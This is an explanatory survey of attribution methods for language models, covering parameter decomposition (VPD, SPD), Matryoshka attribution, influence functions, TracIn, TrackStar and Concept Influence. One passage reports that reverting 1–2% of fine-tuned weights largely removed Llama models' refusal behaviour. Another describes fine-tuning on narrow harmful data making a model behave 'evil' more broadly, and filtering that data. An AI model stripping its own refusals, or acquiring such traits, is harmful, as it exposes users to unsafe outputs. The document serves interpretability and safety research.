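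Using the importance values as masks raises perplexity from about 15 to 20. The model still predicts text reasonably well with a small fraction of its pieces, but it loses much of what it gained late in training. Random masks do less harm because they leave many "unimportant" pieces partly on, which suggests that those pieces still contribute something.

The decomposition also fails its own strict test if the search for harmful masks goes on long enough. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore have a large effect on the output.

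### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers and measuring how much the model's loss rose. For a given number of active units, the loss rose less with VPD. This held whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per reconstructed layer output, or active parameters.

But VPD trains its pieces to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what this comparison measures, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objective, and repeated this for a range of objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. It held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

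The researchers tested whether the pieces had recognisable roles by giving a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as standard transcoders.

A clearer difference concerns feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general unit with several narrow ones. Suppose a layer copies its input using two pieces, one that reads and writes the direction (1, 0) and one that does the same for (0, 1). On the input (0.6, 0.8), both pieces are important. A decomposition could reduce the number of important pieces to one by adding a third piece that copies only (0.6, 0.8) and marking only that piece as important. The output is correct when the first two pieces are removed, but it becomes (1.2, 0.8) when the first is also on and (1.2,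 1.6) when all three are on. VPD's training penalises such a split because it also tests the output with the pieces marked unimportant switched on.

Experiments support this reasoning. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders split their features. VPD's pieces are therefore less likely to be an artefact of how many the experimenter made available.

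### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but VPD's pieces can extend over all the heads in a layer. An attention score is the product of a query vector at one position and a key vector at another. If h and h′ are the incoming vectors at the two positions, the pieces of the query and key matrices split the score into

Σ (V_q·h)(U_q·U_k)(V_k·h′), summed over all pairs of a query piece q and a key piece k

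For each head, U_q and U_k include only that head's entries. The actual calculation also depends on the distance between the positions.

In the model's second layer, one query piece was important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Their interaction was strongest between nearby tokens and appeared in several heads. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. The head that attended most to the previous token put about 60% of its attention there, so someone searching for a single responsible head would have found this one and missed the other heads involved.

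The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and this interaction directs several heads to earlier boundaries in the text. A single head can therefore take part in several computations, each of which can involve several heads. This is a problem for methods that select whole heads, such as the inference-time intervention that Wang and Veitch examined.

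### Tracing and changing a prediction

The VPD researchers traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 58.6%. They searched for the pieces that matter for this word alone, once with the strict test and once by simply masking out the rest.

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest masked out | Probability under harmful masks |
|---|---|---|---|
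| Strict | 150 | 100.0% | 44.3% |
| Simple | 6 | 89.5% | below 0.05% |

The six pieces form an appealing explanation, in which four carry an association with women from "princess" to the next position and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour pronouns that could follow it. Removing the last of those four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

The six pieces are enough to produce "her" in isolation, but they are far from the whole computation. They do not suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. The researchers suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same weakness. One warning sign is a circuit that outperforms the model it came from, as Yao and colleagues' knowledge circuits did by a small margin on new facts.

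The researchers also edited the model by hand to make it complete emoticons such as ":)" as the surprised face ":o". They replaced the write direction of one piece in the third layer, which responds to the first character of an emoticon, with a multiple of the model's output vector for "o". Dai and colleagues had made a similar edit by adding the vector for a new answer to a neuron's outgoing weights, but the piece edited here could read from any combination of neurons.

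The edit worked, although ordinary training could do better. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a weight matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA did less damage to predictions near the emoticon but more across other text. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both. The researchers acknowledge that they picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle them exclusively, so the result shows that such edits are possible but not that they usually work well.

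### How far the method is from large models

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used in many editing experiments is about 120 times as large as the model VPD decomposed. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is about 10,000 times as large. The VPD researchers expect scaling up to require more efficient software and perhaps better ways to find harmful masks and predict importance. They suggest that decomposing a model only on a chosen subset of text could reduce the computation needed.

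Besides the problems of size, the researchers do not know how much resistance to harmful masks a good decomposition should have. As the example with 100 small effects shows, a search for harmful masks can add up minor interference that would never matter in normal use, so requiring complete resistance could rule out good explanations. The researchers also have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so they use its rank and frequency as substitutes.

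Their diagrams rely on gradients, so they show how strongly one piece influences another on a single prompt, but not the full calculation. Grouping pieces into larger mechanisms is also difficult. The current procedure groups pieces that tend to be important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions. Recalling a fact may well be such a mechanism, if the model adds information to the subject's vector at one position and uses it at another.

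### Ranking components with Matryoshka attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) returns to components chosen in advance, such as neurons or attention heads, but learns how to rank them. The method gives each component a trainable score and searches for the ranking that best preserves a behaviour when the model keeps only the top k components, whatever the value of k.

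At each training step, the method picks k at random and turns the scores S into masks:

α = σ(S + c)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method chooses c so that the masks add up to k. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Every mask rises with k, so the selected sets nest like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

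The masks mix each component's normal activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, much as Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects. A mask of 1 keeps the normal activation, and a mask of 0 replaces it completely. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss over all values of k:

minimise over S: average over k of loss(model with masks α)

The method is closely related to the one Dai and colleagues used to compute their scores. After one step of plain gradient descent, its expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, and further training can correct them.

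Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and models, with models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It significantly outperformed all the baselines, which included swapping components one at a time, several gradient methods such as integrated gradients, and two other ways of learning masks. On the benchmark's secret test set, where it ranked connections between components, it scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

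A score near 1 would mean that the selected circuits favour the right answer over the alternative about as strongly as the full model does. A score of 5.6 means they exaggerate that preference, which the benchmark rewards. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and add a measure of how often small circuits still choose the right answer. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

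To attribute behaviour to weights, they compare two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning. If a group of weights has the values w₁ in one version and w₂ in the other, the method uses

w = w₁ + α(w₂ − w₁)

and learns which groups most need to change to produce a behaviour. It scores complete replies and learns from those scores by reinforcement learning, so the behaviour does not have to be a single predicted word. In two Llama models, reverting 1% to 2% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning largely removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, with little loss of general ability.

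This is strong evidence that a small part of the weight change can control a behaviour, but the method attributes the difference between two models rather than everything one model does. The ranking applies to a whole set of prompts, whereas VPD estimates importance separately for each input. The method also doesn't require every combination of removals to preserve the output, so its circuits could have the same gaps as the six-piece explanation of "her".

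### Have these methods found a stored fact?

The main experiments with VPD and Matryoshka attribution do not test whether either method can locate an individual fact. VPD's detailed examples cover pronouns, brackets, attention patterns and emoticons. Matryoshka attribution's tasks include school science questions, which require some knowledge, but the results measure performance on whole tasks.

In the closest test, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used SPD to decompose GPT-2 small with only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active pieces in total. In the first feed-forward layer, two pieces were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods".

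They then removed the corresponding directions from the original model. If û and v̂ are a piece's write and read directions, scaled to length one, the new matrix is

W′ = W − (û·Wv̂)ûv̂ᵀ

These edits substantially lowered the probability of the right sport and had much less effect on other examples. For Bryant, the largest drop required removing one direction at each part of his name. After the edit for Woods, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the link from Woods to golf, not the reverse.

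Christensen and Smith suggest that the network may have stored these facts in its first layer. Causal tracing pointed to a wider range, from the first feed-forward layer to the sixth. They also found that the network still gave the answer about Bryant after they zeroed the entire feed-forward layer where editing that fact worked best. They take this as conclusive evidence that the layer did not store the fact, but the answer could also have survived because the network held a duplicate elsewhere.

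A decomposition trained on only two sentences can also create a shortcut through weights that the original model does not use for those sentences. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only some layers at a time during training, so that the pieces had to work with the original weights in the other layers.

Even if the pieces are genuine, they may help assemble the athletes' names rather than store their sports. Early attention in Qwen models has the same ambiguity. An experimenter could test this by removing the same directions and asking the model where Bryant was born. If the model could still answer that but could no longer name his sport, the case that the pieces store sports would be much stronger. Christensen and Smith do not report such a comparison.

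## How does attribution to parameters differ from attribution to training data?

Christensen and Smith found parts of GPT-2's weights that help it name Kobe Bryant's sport, but the weights contain no record of which documents the model learned the answer from. Training data attribution is the attempt to identify those documents.

Attribution to parameters and attribution to training data depend on different counterfactuals. At the parameter level, the question is how the answer would change if part of the trained model were different. At the data level, it is how the answer would change if an example had counted for more or less during training, which would have produced a different model. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of "Dublin", and let θ stand for all the trained parameters. Then

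parameter effect = f(θ with one part changed) − f(θ)

data effect = f(θ after training without example z) − f(θ)

A researcher can measure the effect of changing a model's parameters by running the model twice, with and without the change. Measuring the effect of changing the training data requires training the model again, so most methods estimate it instead.

### One parameter, two training points

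Suppose a model computes y = θx and trains on two points, (1, 1) and (1, 3), with squared loss:

total loss = (θ − 1)² + (θ − 3)²

The loss is lowest at θ = 2, so for x = 1 the model predicts 2. Setting θ to zero makes every prediction zero, so attribution to parameters assigns the whole prediction to θ. Attribution to training data divides it between the two training points. The fitted value is the average of their targets, 1 and 3, so the first point contributes 0.5 and the second 1.5. Training without the second point would give θ = 1, and training without the first would give θ = 3.

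Someone who had only the fitted parameter could not work out this division, because different datasets can give the same value. Two copies of the point (1, 2) would also give θ = 2, and removing one of them would not change θ.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, give the formula as

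influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the query (a prompt with its answer), and L is the loss. The result is the rate at which the loss on q changes as z gets more weight in training. A negative value means z helps the model give that answer.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the fitted parameters due to the example, which is large in directions where the total loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. Multiplying that shift by the gradient ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on the query.

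In the one-parameter model, the gradient for the second point is 2(θ − 3) = −2, and the second derivative of the total loss is 4. Giving the point an extra weight of ε therefore moves θ by about 2ε/4 = 0.5ε. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1, so the influence function predicts θ = 1.5, while retraining without the point gives θ = 1.

The estimate is half the true shift because H still includes the removed point, which contributed half of the curvature. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. With n points at x = 1, the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 points they differ by 0.1%.

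The formula has more serious problems with neural networks. It assumes a convex loss with a single lowest point that training has reached, and neither assumption holds for a language model. The Hessian H may also have no inverse. For example, if the two-weight model y = w₂w₁x is fitted to the same points, raising one weight and lowering the other doesn't change the loss as long as their product stays 2. H is also very large, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, and inverting it directly takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

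ROME, which edits a single matrix, uses much the same algebra on a manageable scale. For a linear layer with squared error, the Hessian is proportional to the matrix C, which summarises the old keys. The influence-function estimate of the effect of adding a training pair (k\*, v\*) is then a change to W in proportion to

(v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

which is ROME's update before scaling. A ROME edit therefore approximates what the layer would have become with the new fact among its training pairs, and then enlarges that change until the layer returns v\* exactly. These "training pairs" are keys and values inside one layer, however, and not documents.

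### Adding up gradients over training

TracIn, a cheaper method, leaves out the Hessian. A training step on z moves the parameters against the gradient ∇L(z), which lowers the loss on q if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn adds up this similarity over several copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), summed over the saved copies

A positive score here means that the example helped. Because a dot product is a sum over parameters, a researcher can also divide the score among layers. Suppose two documents had the following effects on the answer "Dublin" through two layers:

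| | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Document B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The totals on the right show how much of the learning is attributed to each document, and the totals at the bottom show how much is attributed to each layer. Eichin and colleagues took a similar approach when they studied memorised passages. The layer totals indicate where the parameters changed to produce the answer. Ablating those layers in the finished model might rank them differently, since later training can change what a layer does.

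The choice of parameters also affects which documents appear influential. Akyürek and colleagues compared layers and found that TracIn identified the sources of facts best when it used only the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

### Tracing a fact to its source

To test such methods, Akyürek and colleagues needed facts whose sources they knew. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts labelled with the facts they express, then queried it with LAMA prompts. They kept only queries that the model answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. A method succeeds if it ranks the sentences that state the queried fact above the others.

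They also built a dataset of invented facts about 5,000 numbered entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and its source could use different names for the same entity.

The baseline was BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the language model. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 25 if the first correct sentence is always fourth. For real facts, the table shows each method's better result from the original and fine-tuned models.

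| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of the model's internal vectors | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| Any example with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |

On real facts, a word search called BM25 found the sources better than either method that examined the model, even though those two methods had the advantage of ranking only the correct sentences and about 300 others for each query. On invented facts, both methods clearly beat BM25, but they had the same advantage there.

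Saturation is part of the explanation. If a model has already learned most of a fact in pretraining, the loss on that fact is low and its gradient is small, so gradient-based methods have little to detect. Dai and colleagues had the same problem when scoring neurons, and dealt with it by adding up the gradients as they raised a neuron's activation from zero. Invented facts avoid the problem because the model cannot have learned them in pretraining.

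### Do influential documents state the fact?

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended fact tracing to a model's entire pretraining data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched every passage for the sources of 5,415 facts.

TrackStar computes a gradient for each training passage and for the query. It divides each entry by its typical size, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and reduces the weight of directions that many queries share. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two corrected gradients, so a passage does not rank highly just because its gradient is large. Without this correction for size, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

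Chang and colleagues separated whether a passage states a fact from whether it influences the model's prediction, two properties that earlier tests had combined. They used another language model to judge whether the passage states the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on the passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten passages for each fact.

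| Method | Passage stating the fact in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text-similarity model (Gecko) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model's prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for a step on the sentences TrackStar chose.

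The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because it measures the effect of a gradient step and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The test also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during pretraining. For example, a page from which the model first learned Ireland's capital might have almost no further effect. Even so, the comparison with labelled sentences is evidence that a document can strongly affect an answer without containing it.

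Many influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. For facts whose subject and object appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of the subject's or object's name.

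A document can therefore rank highly simply because it mentions Dublin often, just as a neuron that favours the word "Dublin" in any context can be mistaken for a knowledge neuron.

Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. If that trend continues, the two searches may return more similar results for larger models, although a clear gap remained at 8 billion parameters.

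### Searching in the other direction

Swapping z and q doesn't change the value of the influence formula, because H is symmetric. An experimenter can therefore train the model on its own output and see which training examples are most affected. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes two altered copies of the model, one more likely to produce the output and one less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every training example, though each new output requires another pass through the training data.

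Berdoz and colleagues tested the method, DABGO, on small GPT-2-style models. On Wikipedia text, one training step on the top 20 examples changed the likelihood of the output by 76.7% for DABGO, 68.3% for BM25 and 10.3% for TrackStar, compared with 8.9% for random examples. TrackStar did much better in the C4 experiment. Berdoz and colleagues left out its correction for common query patterns, but a simpler version without any such correction still worked well there. The difference may instead come from using much smaller models, tracing whole generated sentences, or counting falls in likelihood as well as rises.

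Because these models were small, Berdoz and colleagues could test the rankings more directly. For four passages generated by a model trained on literary texts, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples and trained the model again from scratch. The loss on the generated passages was highest after removing the examples DABGO had chosen. Removing examples and retraining is the equivalent of ablation for training data, and it gives the strongest evidence for any of these rankings, but four passages are too few to establish how reliable the method is.

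A still simpler approach is to look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its entire training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, in real time. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

### How far do data attribution methods agree?

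Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate text-similarity model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and had each method score 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

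Agreement between families was low and varied with the task. Methods within a family usually represented the documents in similar ways but did not always rank them similarly. Only the methods based on text-similarity models ranked the documents consistently. The rankings from gradient methods with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated, even though both kinds of method start from the same gradients.

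In a further test, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text-similarity vectors.

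Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing about the full ranking. But the classifier can also succeed by reversing the first method's order, because its only input is the difference between that method's two scores and it can give that input a negative weight. For a single test example, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.6 or −0.6. An average correlation close to zero may therefore mean that two methods agree on some test examples and rank the documents in opposite orders on others.

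The study covers fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, so agreement could differ for pretraining. For now, different methods will probably identify different documents as the source of something a model learned.

### Converting neurons into documents, and documents into neurons

The two levels are harder to compare directly because one method returns neurons and the other returns training examples. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, converted each kind of result into the other.

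To get from neurons to examples, they used Dai and colleagues' method to find the most important neurons for a test question and for every training example. A training example scores highly if the test question's neurons are also near the top of its own list:

score = Σ (2^s − 1) / log₂(m + 1), summed over the shared neurons

where s is the neuron's attribution score for the training example and m is its position in that example's list. Suppose a training example shares two neurons with the test question, one in first place with a score of 1 and one in third place with a score of 0.5. The total is 1/1 + 0.41/2, or about 1.21.

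They went from examples to neurons by finding the training examples most influential for the test question and taking the most important neuron for each example.

The comparison covered three models with 125 to 560 million parameters, fine-tuned for fact-checking, commonsense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attribution to neurons and attribution to training data selected very different examples. In the top 10% of training examples, the neuron-based list and the list from influence functions shared fewer than 20%, while two gradient-based data methods shared more than 80%. The two approaches agreed more on neurons. Direct neuron attribution found most of the neurons identified through influential examples, along with many others.

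Yu and colleagues then set 100 selected neurons to zero and counted how often the model kept its original prediction. A low figure means that the neurons mattered. The results for fact-checking were:

| Neurons set to zero | OPT | Pythia | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Found directly | 67.8% | 99.8% | 68.8% |
| Found through influence functions | 98.6% | 100.0% | 95.2% |

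Direct neuron attribution found neurons with a clear effect in two of the three models. On the other two tasks, no method changed more than about 5% of predictions. Influential training examples were therefore of little use for finding the neurons the model's predictions depended on. This may be because an example can change the model through weights outside that example's top neurons.

In another test, they switched off every feed-forward neuron except the most important one, and the models still kept most of their predictions. The researchers suggest that the attention layers explain this. Keeping one random neuron instead worked about as well, so the result provides little evidence about the selected neuron and suggests that these tasks depend only weakly on feed-forward neurons.

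Models fine-tuned on training examples chosen by influence also did worse than models fine-tuned on the same number of random examples, probably because the chosen examples were less varied. For one model and task, the ten most influential examples for every test question came from the same 30 examples, out of 10,000.

The low overlap may be partly due to the experiment's setup. To save computation, the influence scores used only the weights of the final classification layer, while the neuron scores came from feed-forward layers. The two methods therefore examined different parts of the model and used different counterfactuals. The study also concerns classification, so its results may not apply to single facts such as Ireland's capital.

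### From a direction inside the model to the training data

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the two levels in one calculation. They use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to choose a direction v in one layer's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". They measure the strength of the trait on input x as v·a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation vector. They then use the gradient of v·a(x) in the influence formula in place of the gradient of the loss on a query. This estimates which training examples strengthen or weaken the model's activation along v.

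The aim is to avoid the superficial matches that a single query can produce. In one test, the prompt was about revenge, and the model's violent reply also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence identified examples involving criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

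Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They used four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest, and had another language model rate how evil its replies were. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced evil replies more effectively than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

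A much faster method, the vector filter, computes v·a(z) for each training example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs the inverse Hessian to be calculated separately. On a real collection of assistant conversations, fine-tuning on all the data raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same ability to follow instructions. But the filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistaken arithmetic, in which the harmful examples do not resemble the behaviour they cause.

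The vector filter fails here because it finds examples that already activate the direction, whereas Concept Influence estimates how training on an example would change the parameters.

This work connects documents to a direction in the activations rather than to particular parameters. The same formula could connect them to parameters if it were used with parameter decomposition. Each of VPD's rank-one pieces computes the dot product of its read direction with the incoming vector, which has the same form as v·a(x). A researcher could therefore ask which documents most affect the activity of a piece that helps to name Bryant's sport. Kowal and colleagues mention circuits and similar decompositions as future work.

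### Access, cost, checks and decisions

| | Parameter-level attribution | Data-level attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and activations of the finished model | Training data and, for most methods, the model's weights |
| Cost | Often seconds per fact, although parameter decomposition needs its own training run | For gradient methods, a calculation for every training example |
| Direct check | Change the part and run the model again | Remove the example and train the model again |
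| Decision it can inform | Whether and where to edit this model | What to correct, remove or add before the next training run |

Someone who downloads a model without its training data can search for knowledge neurons or apply ROME, but cannot search for the documents behind an answer. The developer can do both, but searching for documents can take far more storage. TrackStar's index of C4 takes up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, while Dai and colleagues' search for neurons needs no such index. New queries can reuse TrackStar's index, but a new model needs a new one.

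Editing parameters takes less compute than retraining a model, which also affects how thoroughly researchers can check their results. Wang and Veitch could compare edits at selected and random sites because they could return to the original model after each edit. Repeating that comparison with documents would require a new training run for every set removed, so Chang and colleagues used a single extra training step instead.

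Redundant documents are as much a problem for attribution as duplicate neurons. If a thousand training pages contain the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, removing one may not change the model's output, so a score of zero does not show that the page contributed nothing.

Suppose a model gives Ireland's capital as Cork. An edit can change the answer in that copy of the model, but a new model trained on the same data may learn the mistake again. If a web page caused the error, correcting the page helps the next model but doesn't change the current one. However, there may be no such page. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers, only 28.5% had a supporting passage among the top ten, and many of those supported answers were correct alternatives. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, as if the model had guessed. In such cases, adding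 documents that state the fact would probably help more than deleting the influential ones.

Deleting documents can be a crude way to remove a behaviour, even when attribution finds the right ones. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and others used influence functions to trace toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The document scores reflected common words and isolated odd tokens as well as toxic passages. When the researchers instead identified small clusters of toxic tokens and penalised them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

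Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one does not justify another. In the one-parameter model, for example, the influence function correctly gives the effect of slightly changing the second point's weight, but its estimate for removing the point is wrong by half. It also cannot predict the effect of replacing (1, 3) with (1, 5) unless the researcher computes the new point's gradient. Matlin and colleagues add that data which once helped a model learn may be of little use to it later. A high influence score is therefore evidence about how the model came to give an answer, but a developer would still need to test whether more data of the same kind would improve later answers.
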